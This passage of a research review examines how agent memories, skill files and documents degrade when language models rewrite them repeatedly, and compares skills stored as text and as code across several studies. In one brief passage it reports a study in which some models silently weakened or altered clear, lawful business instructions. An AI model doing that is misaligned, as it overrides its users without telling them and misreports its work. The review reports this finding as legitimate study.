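| Lessons that it only adds to, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Raw records, with no lessons | 76.6 |

In these figures, forbidding rewriting in place gained only 6.8 points, while also hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20, although Zhang, Lin and colleagues call rewriting in place the most damaging single step. A model that reads its old lessons while writing new ones apparently carries their errors over, even if it leaves the old text untouched. ACE's Curator works this way because it has to read the playbook to identify what is missing. Lessons written without access to earlier ones still did worse than the raw records, so some useful information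 was lost when the model turned a solution into advice.

Rewriting a lesson often removes the condition under which it applies. In ALFWorld, some tasks require moving an object, and others require cleaning it before putting it down. Repeated summarizing turned lessons about one kind of task into advice that seemed to fit both, which misled the agent. Frequent updating made such errors worse. On 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 always solved without a memory, lessons written from all the solutions in one pass did no harm. When the model updated the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 52.6 percent of the same puzzles by the tenth round.

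Raw records also did well against ACE on established benchmarks. On ALFWorld, each of three models did better with the full records of earlier attempts in its prompt than with an ACE playbook. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 90 percent of the time with the records, 79 percent with ACE and 54 percent with no memory. Results on AppWorld were mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with ACE, at 74 percent, compared with at most 70 percent with any selection of records.

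In 2023, Shinn and colleagues had found the opposite. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, adding a written reflection improved results by 8 percentage points over giving the agent only the record of its last attempt. The two findings may be compatible, because the 2023 records were of failed attempts, which don't reveal the right answer, while the 2026 ALFWorld records came from experts who had completed the tasks. Another possible reason for the difference is that newer models can read far more text at once. A written reflection seems most useful when an agent has no successful example to imitate, a situation in which a library of programs can't help.

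Repeated updating still causes problems for more capable models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues let four recent models freely inspect, revise and delete their own memories while working through the puzzles. GPT-5.5 started at 78 percent without a memory, peaked at 80 and fell to 68 by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 percent and then dropped to 48, still better than having no memory. In a separate test, models could either keep raw records or summarize them. They mostly kept the records and generally solved more puzzles than models that had to summarize at every step.

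Raw records grow without limit, though, so an agent that works long enough has to shorten them. Commercial systems still give this job to models. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and reorganizes its memories. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), customers can let the process change the memories automatically or check each change before it takes effect.

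## What survives when language models rewrite programs, documents and stories

A model that reorganizes an agent's memory every night rewrites the file 365 times a year, so even small errors could add up. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how quickly this happens. Its Microsoft Research benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has a model edit the same document many times, each time in a fresh session with no record of the earlier edits. In this respect it resembles a lineage of agents handing down a single file.

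### Edits that should cancel out

To score an edited document, one normally needs a correct version to compare it with. Laban and colleagues get around this by pairing every edit with its inverse. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organization. The model first splits the ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges these files into one ledger in order of date. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference between the first ledger and the last is an error. The two edits make one round trip, and the main experiment runs ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions:

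score after k interactions = similarity(original, document after k/2 round trips)

The benchmark covers 52 domains, including Python code, crystallography, music notation, recipes and fiction. It has 310 sets of real documents, each with 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and five to ten possible edits. The model also receives documents on related topics that it doesn't need for the task.

Each domain has its own program for measuring similarity. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40, 40 and 20 percent of the score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score substantially, while writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms has no effect. General-purpose measures were much less reliable. Embeddings and language models used as judges tended to overrate documents that looked right but contained serious errors.

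### How much the models lost

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. On average, the documents lost half of their content over 20 interactions, counting missing and incorrect material. With the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, the loss was about 25 percent. The third column of this table shows what the final score would have been if every round trip had preserved the same share as the first.

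| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 20, at constant loss | After 20, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72.2 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55.0 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 55.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39.4 | 64.1 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | under 0.1 | 14.7 |

If Gemini's score had kept falling at the rate of the first round trip, it would have been 0.722 after ten (0.968^10). The measured score was almost nine points higher, so the loss slowed down. The first round trip also predicts the models' final ranking poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were less than half a point apart after it and almost 16 points apart at the end.

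The loss slows partly because the edits repeat. Most sets of documents have fewer than ten edits, so the later round trips reuse some of them. Gemini's loss was close to constant for the first 12 interactions, which left it at 83.9 percent compared with a predicted 82.3, but it lost only three more points in the remaining eight. In a separate test on part of the benchmark, GPT 5.4 ended at 87.1 percent after repeating a single edit ten times, but at 66.9 percent when the edits varied. A model that repeats an edit apparently settles into a fairly stable cycle, while each new kind of edit introduces new errors.

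Differences between documents also slow the average decline. Suppose that a fifth of the documents lose 16 percent of their remaining content in every round trip and the others lose nothing. The average content retained is 96.8 percent after one round trip, like Gemini's, and 83.5 percent after ten. The decline slows because the fragile documents have little left to lose, even though each document's rate of loss stays the same.

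Laban and colleagues extended the relays to 100 interactions for four models, and the losses did not level off for any of them. GPT 5.4, the best of the four, ended at 58.7 percent.

### Rare failures, missing text and altered text

Most documents declined in occasional large drops, although the averages suggest steady wear. For every model, at least 80 percent of the loss came from round trips that lowered the score by ten points or more. Between these drops, a document often lost almost nothing. Gemini had at least one such drop in 38 percent of its relays, compared with 55 percent for GPT 5.4 and 96 percent for GPT 4o. The better models made fewer large errors and made them later, but they were no better at avoiding small ones. Context collapse, in which one rewrite erased most of an agent's lessons, is an extreme case of the same pattern.

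Many generations of agents could therefore inherit a nearly perfect file before one rewrite ruins it for all later generations. A simple comparison with the previous version would catch some of these failures, if the agent keeps that version and the damage is easy to see.

Deleted text is easier to notice than altered text because the document gets shorter. To separate deletion from corruption, where content is present but wrong, Laban and colleagues counted elements such as ledger entries before and after the edits. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 80 percent, they attribute five points of the loss to deletion and 15 to corruption. Deletion accounted for 70 to 73 percent of the loss in the weak models GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 percent in Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The models differed less in a second analysis, which labelled individual failures by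 type and found that deletion made up 28 to 43 percent of each model's failures.

Corrupted information may well be worse for a successor than missing information. A successor can look up a deadline or ask about it if the entry is missing, but has no reason to if the entry gives the wrong date.

Longer files also degraded more. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 percent on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 percent on documents of 10,000 tokens. The difference was only about seven points after a single round trip. Some agents' memories are even longer, including the one that collapsed.

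Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models basic tools for reading and writing files and running Python. All four did worse with the tools, by about six points on average. They could have used code to change only part of a file, but they often wrote out the whole file instead. GPT 5.4, which used code the most, used it for only 45 percent of its edits. This is an argument for designs like ACE's, where ordinary software merges the changes.

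### Python as the exception

Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python files without loss, which Laban and colleagues define as a score of at least 98 percent after 20 interactions. Python was the only domain in which most of the models reached that level. Even Gemini reached it in only 11 of the 52 domains.

The models in this experiment had no tools, so unlike Voyager they couldn't test the programs by running them. The results suggest that recent models can keep a program largely intact through many rewrites even when nothing tests it. The results don't show that the program still works, because the benchmark compares the parsed documents, and a file that scores 98 percent could contain one wrong number that makes it useless.

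Some evidence suggests that formal notation protects content. A program has a strict grammar, and its meaning depends on exact names and symbols, so a model has less freedom to rephrase it than a paragraph of advice. Laban and colleagues examined which features of a document predicted GPT 5.2's score after one round trip. Documents that read like ordinary prose scored lower, and documents with many numbers and symbols scored somewhat higher.

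But formal notation isn't enough to prevent degradation, since other formal notations degraded too. Most models scored below 98 percent on both crystal structure files, which use a standard format that software can read, and musical scores, which are also written in a formal language. Laban and colleagues name music notation among the areas where models did worse. Textile patterns, another strict notation, also had low scores, while chess games and descriptions of molecules had relatively high ones.

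Repetition predicted the scores about as well as the absence of prose did. Chess records and molecule files reuse the same few patterns, whereas textile patterns have a more varied vocabulary. Both effects were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, so neither explains why Python in particular did so well.

Familiarity probably explains part of this. Models see a great deal of Python in training, and developers can automatically reward them for programs that pass tests. Laban and colleagues suggest such checkable rewards as a likely reason models do best in programming and other structured domains. If this is right, the advantage applies to popular programming languages more than to code in general, and an agent that stores its skills in an obscure robot-control language may not get the benefit that Python provides.

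The type of edit also mattered. GPT 5.2 did worse when it had to split and merge files or sort material into categories, and better when it had to change individual words. A model splits, merges and sorts material when it reorganizes an agent's notes. These effects were also small, and they were measured in only one model.

### What the benchmark leaves out

DELEGATE-52 tests only edits that a later edit can undo. It excludes summaries because they omit material on purpose, so no instruction could restore the original from them. Its scores therefore measure only unintended losses. They don't predict how much an agent's notes lose in compaction, because a summary adds intended losses to these.

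The scores may slightly overstate the models' performance, because in about one step in six the model carried out only part of the requested edit, which made the edit easier to undo. The scores of different domains also aren't on a common scale, because each similarity program counts different things. A ten-point loss may not be equally serious in a recipe and a Python file. In IT Brew's *What does that mean for the IT pros building agents?*, Laban says the measured errors come from a stress test for long chains of edits and don't reflect business outcomes.

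Models have also improved since the test. GPT 5.4, released in March 2026, scored 71.5 percent, while GPT 4o, released 16 months earlier, scored 14.7 percent, so the best models of late 2026 probably lose less than their predecessors did. The rate of loss depends on the model and shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the prose channel.

### The telephone game

A similarity score measures how far a text has moved from its original, but not in which direction. The most useful experiments on direction are older ones based on the children's game of telephone, in which a message passes from one player to the next. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a text written by a person, had it produce a new text from it, and passed the result to another instance of the same model, for 50 generations.

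The study used six models, which are now old and weak. The largest were Llama3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, and the others included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Each chain followed one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it for a new text, or continue it. With 20 starting texts and five chains for each combination of text, model and instruction, there were 1,800 chains.

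Perez and colleagues tracked four properties. Toxicity is the probability, according to an automatic classifier, that a text is rude or disrespectful. Positivity runs from −1 for very negative language to 1 for very positive. Difficulty roughly estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, based on sentence length and the share of hard words. Length is the number of characters.

Toxicity fell quickly to nearly zero, whatever the starting text. Positivity stayed close to its original spread when the models rephrased the text, but changed more when they took inspiration from it or continued it. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B lengthened them. The difficulty of a text could barely change in one step but change greatly over many.

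As in DELEGATE-52, comparing models after the first step could be misleading. When the models took inspiration from toxic texts, Mistral-7B looked less toxic than Llama3-8B after one generation, but Llama3-8B was much less toxic after nine.

### How to estimate an attractor

An attractor is a form toward which repeated rewriting pulls a text, whatever its starting point. To find one, Perez and colleagues plotted a property of each final text against the same property of the text that started the chain. They then fitted a straight line:

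final value = I + s × initial value

Here I is the line's intercept and s is its slope. If the same line also described the next 50 generations, and the 50 after that, the values would approach a fixed point, the attractor:

position = I / (1 − s)  strength = 1 − s

Suppose, using invented numbers for text length, that I is 300 characters and s is 0.4. The attractor is then 300 / 0.6 = 500 characters. A text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 700 after 50 generations and to 580 after 100. A text of 200 characters grows to 380 and then to 452. The strength of 0.6 means that every 50 generations remove 60 percent of the remaining distance to 500.

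The slope s is the same kind of quantity as heritability, but it covers 50 generations instead of one. If every generation contributed equally, a slope of 0.4 would correspond to about 0.98 per generation, so an experimenter who examined only one step would see almost perfect inheritance. At a strength of 1, the final text does not depend on the starting text, so selection has nothing to act on.

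Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. Their method identifies one whenever the slope lies between −1 and 1, even if the pull is weak, so the attractors' strengths are more informative than their presence. Attractors were strongest for toxicity, and were weaker in Llama3-70B and GPT-4o-mini than in most of the other models. The researchers also estimated the attractors from the first ten generations alone and judged, only by eye, that these estimates agreed well with the texts at generation 50.

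Instructions to continue a text produced the strongest attractors, and instructions to rephrase it produced the weakest. In additional experiments, Perez and colleagues confirmed that the more freedom an instruction leaves, the stronger the attractors are. The model presumably falls back on its own tendencies when the instruction leaves choices open.

Some of these habits come from fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Perez and colleagues compared the raw and fine-tuned versions of two models. Fine-tuning shifted the length attractor toward shorter texts and the difficulty attractor toward harder ones. It also seemed to strengthen the pull toward politeness. A developer can therefore change the direction in which a lineage's notes drift by training the model differently, without editing the notes.

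### Asking for accuracy

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026, first published in 2025) tests the effect of instructions more directly. It reviews 576 simulations of social behaviour by language models and argues that many of their results come from the wording of the prompts. It repeats five of these simulations, including a telephone game by Liu and colleagues in which agents had to pass a message on "as accurately as possible".

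The replication ran GPT-3.5 in chains of 15 agents. Each of 20 messages was run five times under each of three conditions, for 100 chains per condition. The agents received either the original instruction, no instruction about accuracy, or an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible. An embedding model measured how close in meaning each message remained to the original.

Without the request for accuracy, the messages lost their meaning significantly faster. Their decline did not differ significantly from that of messages whose senders were trying to be inaccurate, but with a p-value of 0.079 and only 100 chains in each condition, this does not show that the two conditions are equivalent. Embeddings were also among the measures that overrated damaged documents in DELEGATE-52, so the similarity scores may not reflect errors in details such as names and amounts.

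*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the request for accuracy as a flaw because Liu and colleagues wanted to learn about rumours among people, who receive no such instruction. For agents that inherit files, the request is a design choice, since whoever writes the compaction prompt can ask for exact wording, a short overview, or whatever the model considers useful. The same model can produce a faithful or unfaithful chain of copies from the same note depending on that prompt, so a measurement of copy fidelity is incomplete without it.

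The paper also criticizes Liu and colleagues and Perez and colleagues for having agents merely paraphrase a message. People absorb a story into what they already know and retell it from memory. An agent that summarizes its notes after a week of work is doing something closer to this than to paraphrasing, so its notes could change more than the telephone experiments suggest.

### Random loss and drift in one direction

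A note that loses 5 percent of its sentences at random in every rewrite keeps only about 36 percent of them after 20 generations. But if ten lineages start from the same note, any given sentence has an almost 99 percent chance of surviving in at least one of them. Different lineages lose different sentences, so together they still hold nearly the whole note. Even when two lineages lose the same amount of text, one may keep something important that the other loses, and selection can favour the one that kept it.

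Now suppose the model always drops the same kind of sentence, such as a qualification or an exception. All ten lineages lose those sentences within a few generations, and making more copies doesn't help. In the Price equation's transmission term, random errors that raise a trait as often as they lower it roughly cancel out. Drift in one direction gives the term the same sign in every generation, so selection has to keep counteracting it.

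An experimenter can tell random loss from drift by running several chains from the same text and comparing their errors. Errors that differ from chain to chain are mostly random, while errors that the chains share come from drift. The fall in toxicity in the telephone game is a clear case of drift, since chains with very different starting texts all ended at the same level. The sudden failures in DELEGATE-52 look more like random loss, but its scores can't confirm this because they don't show the direction of an error. A recipe, for example, loses as many points for too much butter as for too little.

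Newer models also make errors in a consistent direction. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Su, 2026) examined systems in which a senior agent writes a final answer from its subordinates' reports. The tests imitate peer review, appeals courts and parliamentary inquiries, and cover eight models and over 12,000 episodes. Senior agents adopted a planted procedural error in only 2.9 percent of rulings, but they dropped limitations that witnesses had stated in up to 65 percent of the claims they cited. Reminding the agents of their duties reduced such failures but did not eliminate them.

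When a rewrite drops a claim's limitations, the claim becomes stronger, and nothing in the new text shows that it was once qualified, so the next agent to summarize it can't restore them. This is one way a chain of agents could turn "this worked once, on a small file" into "this works".

Models can also change instructions on purpose. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful and clear business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and measured how often each model weakened or altered the instructions without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8 percent of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7 percent, compared with an average of 5.8 percent for the other 13 models. Both Claude models are newer than those in DELEGATE-52, so newer models aren't necessarily more faithful.

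These were single drafts, and nobody has shown that the rates would stay the same over a chain of rewrites. A lineage that always uses one model would repeat that model's preferences in every generation, while one that alternates between models might drift less consistently. When AlShikh objected to 65 of the Claude models' changes, the model admitted in about three quarters of the cases that it had substituted its own judgement. But AlShikh knew the original request, and a successor that has only the rewritten file couldn't tell from it that anything had been changed.

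## The same experience stored as text and as code: studies with opposite results

A lesson can fail to help a successor even if no model rewrites it, because the first agent may have stored it in a form the successor can't use well. Two studies stored the same kind of experience once as text and once as code, then compared how agents did on later tasks. Code did better in the 2025 study, but text did better in the 2026 study. Both measured how often agents completed tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about expression fidelity.

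### Functions that must run before the agent keeps them

In the 2025 study, Wang and colleagues turned successful attempts on websites into Python functions. They compared this method, Agent Skill Induction (ASI), with Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), a 2024 system that three of them had helped develop. AWM also learns from successful attempts, but it describes each procedure in text and adds that text to the model's input.

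In both systems, the agent receives one task after another and never sees the correct answers, so a model judges whether each attempt succeeded. ASI discards attempts judged unsuccessful. It deletes steps that caused errors from the remaining attempts and shortens the agent's reasoning from about 88 to 13 tokens per step. A model then writes functions from what is left, under instructions to keep each function to two to five steps and make it reusable in similar tasks.

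Next comes a test on the website. In one task, an agent had to count the customer reviews that mention the word "satisfied". The code below shows the agent's steps and the version that ASI prepared for the test, in simplified form:

```python
# The original attempt
click("Marketing")
click("All Reviews")
fill(757, "satisfied")
click("Search")
send_msg_to_user("2")

# The version for the test
open_marketing_reviews()
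search_reviews("satisfied")
```

The model replaced the first four steps with calls to two new functions. ASI then cut the last step, which sends the user the answer. Keeping that step in the test would give the user the correct answer even if both functions did nothing. For the same reason, ASI always removes ordinary steps after the last call to a new function. It runs the remaining steps, and the agent has to finish the task itself.

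A function enters the library only if the agent called it, every call changed something on the page, and a model judged the completed task correct. Like Voyager's self-check, the last condition depends on a model's judgment, so a function that passes can still contain mistakes.

Wang and colleagues tested the systems on WebArena, a benchmark with 812 tasks on simulated websites. All three agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, for every role. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

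| Website | No skills | Text (AWM) | Code (ASI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 32.6 | 34.8 | 40.1 |
| Shop administration | 36.8 | 39.0 | 44.0 |
| Discussion forum | 36.8 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| Software development | 26.1 | 28.9 | 32.2 |
| Maps | 38.5 | 39.4 | 43.1 |
| Tasks across several sites | 20.8 | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| All tasks | 32.7 | 36.3 | 40.4 |

The paper's abstract reports that ASI improved success rates by 23.5 percent over no skills and 11.3 percent over text, but these are relative gains, equal to 7.7 and 4.1 percentage points. The paper includes significance tests for two smaller experiments but not for this one. Agents using code skills also took fewer steps per task, averaging 5.0 compared with 5.6 without skills and 5.9 with text.

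This saving matters more in longer jobs. Wang and colleagues created about five tasks per website that each combine several requests, such as putting five products in a basket. Averaged over the five websites, agents reached 41 percent of the intermediate goals without skills, 59 percent with text and 80 percent with code. In one task, a customer needed new billing and shipping addresses. The agent without skills used up its 50 steps moving around the shop. The agent with text finished in 27 steps, and the agent with code finished in four because it had one function for opening the address page and another for filling in the whole form.

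### Separating the test from the format

Unlike AWM's skills, ASI's have passed a test, and the agent can call them instead of just reading them. To separate the effects of these two differences, Wang and colleagues tried two intermediate versions on the shopping site. One put the tested functions in the agent's memory as text to consult, and the other first converted them into written workflows like AWM's.

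| Skills | How the agent uses them | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untested text | Reads them | 32.6 |
| Tested code | Reads them | 36.4 |
| Tested code, converted to text | Reads them | 39.0 |
| Tested code | Calls them | 40.1 |

Tested text scored only 1.1 points below tested code, a difference of two tasks out of 187. Testing the text raised its score by 6.4 points. The gain may be smaller, because AWM's untested text scored 34.8 percent on the same site in the main comparison, which would make the gain 4.2 points. Either way, testing accounts for most of ASI's advantage on this site.

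The test was also hard to pass. New functions passed it in only 15.6 percent of turns, while AWM added new text in 31.4 percent. Some of AWM's text was poor. One workflow was titled "Search for gaming accessories within a date range", although its steps would work for almost any product. Another combined searching for a product with adding it to a wish list, which is poor guidance for an agent that should put the product in its basket.

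The tested text is good because of the code it came from: ASI wrote functions, ran them, and converted only the ones that passed into prose. A lineage of agents could do the same, using code to discover which procedures work and prose to pass them on. Agents did worse with code they could read but not call than with this converted text, partly because they kept trying to call the functions anyway.

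### A sorting function on another shop's website

Like Voyager's programs, ASI's functions depend on the interface the agent wrote them for. Wang and colleagues tested skills from three simulated sites on real ones, Reddit, Google Maps and the retailer Target, giving the agents ten tasks on each. The function for searching a shop also worked on Target, but a function for sorting products didn't, because it selected an option from a drop-down menu and Target's sorting control opens a sidebar.

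The agents often recognized such mismatches and rarely tried the outdated functions. They therefore did little harm, but they also helped little unless the agent could work out from the code what the new page required. AWM's workflows are also tied to particular pages because they contain the numbers of individual buttons and text fields.

The average success rate on the three real sites was 61 percent without skills, 79 percent with text and 87 percent with code. The difference between text and code wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.17), but the agent with code again needed significantly fewer steps. On Google Maps, the agent with text did slightly better.

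### Eleven models and two sizes of skill

Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) found in *Break It Down, Pass It On* that text did better than code in a broader comparison. They tested 11 models, from small ones with 4 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks came from three benchmarks: 417 from AppWorld, which simulates apps; 300 from OfficeBench, which involves emails, documents and spreadsheets; and 92 from KramaBench, which requires small programs to analyse scientific data.

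Each agent worked through a series of tasks, wrote skills as it went, and could retrieve up to five earlier ones at a time. Every skill had a short description and a body. In the text version, the body was a note about the procedure and its pitfalls. In the code version, it was a Python function with the pitfalls in comments, and the model could both call the function and read its source. The software searched only the descriptions, so retrieval worked the same way for both formats.

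Feng and colleagues also varied how much experience went into each skill. One agent wrote a single skill from each whole task, while the other divided the task into subtasks and wrote a skill from each. In one AppWorld task, an agent had to order all the weightlifting benches in a shopping basket. The whole-task agent wrote a function that kept this product's name as its default input. The subtask agent wrote three functions that work for any product, for logging in, filtering the basket and placing the order.

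The table shows the average success rate, in percent, across all models and benchmarks. Dividing a task into subtasks helps even without skills, so the effect of skills is the difference within each row.

| Source of the skills | No skills | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| Subtasks | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |

Skills from whole tasks made the agents worse, and code hurt more than text. Skills from subtasks helped, text by 1.9 points and code by 0.5. The 95 percent confidence intervals for text and code overlap in both cases. However, text also did better than code when Feng and colleagues reran four of the models with the tasks in a different order.

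To test whether the skills caused the difference between the two rows, Feng and colleagues gave the subtask agent's library to the whole-task agent. With two of the models, the whole-task agent scored an average of 9.9 points higher than with its own skills. The skill files therefore improved results even for an agent that worked differently from the one that wrote them.

### One model that stopped too early and one that preferred code

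The averages hide large differences between models. These are the success rates of three of them on AppWorld, in percent:

| Model | Source of the skills | No skills | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Whole tasks | 27.3 | 17.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Subtasks | 26.4 | 25.2 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | Whole tasks | 7.4 | 18.0 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Subtasks | 27.3 | 35.5 | 35.7 |
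| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole tasks | 68.1 | 58.0 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Subtasks | 68.3 | 72.4 | 77.5 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, completed almost no tasks when it had functions made from whole tasks. In 69 percent of cases, it called a stored function once, treated the job as finished, and quit within two steps. Without skills, it quit that early in 0.2 percent of cases. The function's steps ran exactly as stored, but this high expression fidelity was no advantage because the steps had come from a different task, and often from a failed attempt.

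Without this one model, the average loss from whole-task code shrinks from 4.1 points to about 2.5, and text's average lead over code in the same row shrinks from 2.9 points to about 1.7.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, code from whole tasks was the worst option and code from subtasks was the best, scoring 25 points higher. Gemini's subtask code also beat text on OfficeBench, but not on KramaBench. Qwen3-235B gained a good deal even from whole-task skills, which fits a wider pattern that such skills helped mainly where an agent did very badly without them.

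### Specificity, abstractness and their product

Feng and colleagues suggest that a good skill must resemble real tasks closely, but not only one or two of them. They measure both properties by comparing the skill's embedding with those of all N task instructions in a benchmark. Specificity is the probability that the skill is at least as similar to its closest task as two randomly chosen tasks are to each other. Abstractness is the share of the tasks to which the skill is effectively relevant:

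abstractness = exp(H) / N

utility = specificity × abstractness

To find H, one divides each similarity by 0.1, takes the exponential and scales the results to add up to 1. H is the entropy of these shares, which measures how evenly they are spread. Abstractness ranges from 1/N, when one task dominates completely and exp(H) is 1, to 1, when all the similarities are equal and exp(H) is N.

Here is an invented example with three pieces of shopping advice and four tasks:

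| Advice | Similarity to the four tasks | Specificity | Abstractness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to find one particular deodorant | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| How to search and check a product's title | 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| "Work carefully" | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The first piece of advice is too narrow, and the last is too vague to resemble any task. The second is moderately close to all four tasks and has the highest utility.

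In Feng and colleagues' experiments, agents succeeded more often when they retrieved skills with higher utility. When tasks were grouped by that utility, the whole-task agent's success rate rose from 14.0 percent in the lowest group to 24.5 percent in the highest, and the subtask agent's rose from 22.8 to 31.0 percent. Some of this may reflect differences between the benchmarks, since utility and success were both lowest on AppWorld and both highest on KramaBench.

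A second experiment avoids this problem. Feng and colleagues split each library at its median utility and let an agent use only one half at a time. The higher-utility half gave higher success in all six comparisons, but by more than three points in only two.

Text skills had higher utility than code skills on every benchmark, and subtask skills usually had higher utility than whole-task skills. Text skills probably did better than code because models describe functions in terms closer to the original task. A search using a task's own instructions would have found 88 percent of the whole-task functions that came from it, but only 76 percent of the text skills. On KramaBench, many text descriptions kept the method for preparing the data but left out the subject of the question. This makes a text skill harder to find for its original task but useful for more of the other tasks.

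The score depends only on the descriptions, so it predicts whether a skill is relevant but not whether it works. For example, it can't detect a function that crashes or a note that gives bad advice.

### Why the studies may disagree

Testing is the most plausible explanation for the opposite results. ASI kept a function only after running it and judging the completed task. Feng and colleagues removed functions that failed to load, but they didn't check whether the others achieved anything. Their agents also wrote skills from tasks they had failed, and these made up 75 to 83 percent of the skills, depending on format and size. The share was highest for functions from whole tasks.

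An untested mistake is probably more dangerous in code than in text. A model that reads a doubtful note can skip a step or adapt it, but a function may carry out several steps before the model sees any result. If so, testing should help code more than text, and removing the test could turn an advantage for code into an advantage for text.

Neither study proves this. Wang and colleagues let agents call only tested functions, while Feng and colleagues stored both kinds of skill without testing them. Untested text is the only condition the studies share, though AWM first discarded attempts that a model judged unsuccessful. Adding ASI's test to the agents in Feng and colleagues' study would check this directly.

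Skill size also complicates the comparison between the two studies. Feng and colleagues classify ASI as a whole-task method because it learns from complete attempts. But ASI is designed to produce functions of two to five steps and can extract several from one attempt, so its skills resemble the subtask skills in the second study. Some of AWM's workflows were broader, so part of ASI's advantage over AWM may come from smaller skills rather than from code.

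The tasks probably matter too. On a website, an agent without stored functions clicks and types one step at a time, so a function that combines five steps saves it a lot of work and leaves fewer chances for mistakes. In AppWorld and KramaBench, agents already write Python and can combine several operations themselves, so a stored function saves them less work. A warning about a misleading file or an unusual input is still useful to them.

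Differences between models are a weaker explanation. Wang and colleagues used one leading model, while Feng and colleagues used 11, most of them small. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that strong models may benefit more from code. Yet across all 11 models, Feng and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's success without skills and the gap between its results with code and with text.

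Format had a fairly small effect in both studies when other things were equal. It made a difference of 1.1 points among tested skills on the shopping site and 1.4 points among skills from subtasks. Testing had a larger effect than format in the first study, as did the size of the skills in the second.

### How to test a written skill

A written skill can't run by itself, but researchers can test it by giving it to an agent and checking the agent's work. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLGEN*, do this by having an agent attempt the same tasks with and without a skill file. A task that the agent completes only with the file counts as a repair, and one that it completes only without the file counts as a regression:

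net gain = repairs − regressions

The method writes a file from an agent's successes and failures, tests it, and revises it for up to eight rounds. It keeps the version with the largest net gain. If that gain is less than two tasks, or less than 5 percent of the tasks tested, it discards the file.

The newest version was often not the best. By the eighth round, agents using the latest file did 3.1 points worse on average than agents without one, while the best version so far improved results by 8.1 points. The 8.1-point figure is somewhat too high because the best version was chosen and measured on the same tasks. On new tasks, the finished skills improved average success by 3.3 to 10.1 points, depending on the model.

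A lineage that always passes on its latest rewrite could therefore get steadily worse, even if some of its earlier versions were good. To prevent this, it would need to keep the old versions and compare them on real tasks. Ma and colleagues made this comparison with software outside the agent, but the procedure doesn't require a person.

The test can also pass a skill file that does more harm than good. With one such file, the small model Llama-3.1-8B completed 51 household tasks that it had failed without the file, but failed 57 that it had completed without it. This harm is easy to miss if one looks only at the tasks that the skill fixed.

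Testing also requires some way to tell whether a task is complete, which an unsupervised lineage might not have. In *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote their own tests from public sources. Such a test can check the number of rows in a well-known dataset, for example, or the documented format of a program's output. The agents never saw the benchmark's real tests while they wrote and revised their skills.

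On SkillsBench, this raised success from 25.5 to 43.6 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 25.0 to 42.1 percent with GPT-5.2. Human-written skills gave 44.5 and 44.8 percent. So agents can sometimes select good skills without human feedback, at least where public references exist. On the manufacturing tasks, all the automatic methods Yan and colleagues tried failed completely with Claude, and their own method also failed with GPT-5.2.

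### The same file with different readers

A successor may run on a different model from its predecessor, and a skill that helped the first model may help the second much less. *SKILLREVISE* (2026) measures this with skill files for individual tasks. GPT-5.5 writes a file, an agent uses it, and automatic tests check the result. If the agent fails, GPT-5.5 identifies a fault in the file and corrects it, up to three times. The system keeps the version that did best.

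One of these tasks was to update a spreadsheet embedded in a presentation. GPT-5.5 completed it without a skill, but failed when it followed the first version of the skill file, because an unrelated exchange rate changed from 0.127 to an invalid value. The revised skill file tells the agent to record the existing cells, change only the intended one, and then compare the rest with the recorded values. This prevents the error only if the agent makes the comparison.

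The researchers then gave four other models the final files, unchanged, for 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had completed using those files. The table shows how many of the 57 tasks each model completed. The last column shows the results with files that GPT-5.5 had revised for each model in response to that model's failures.

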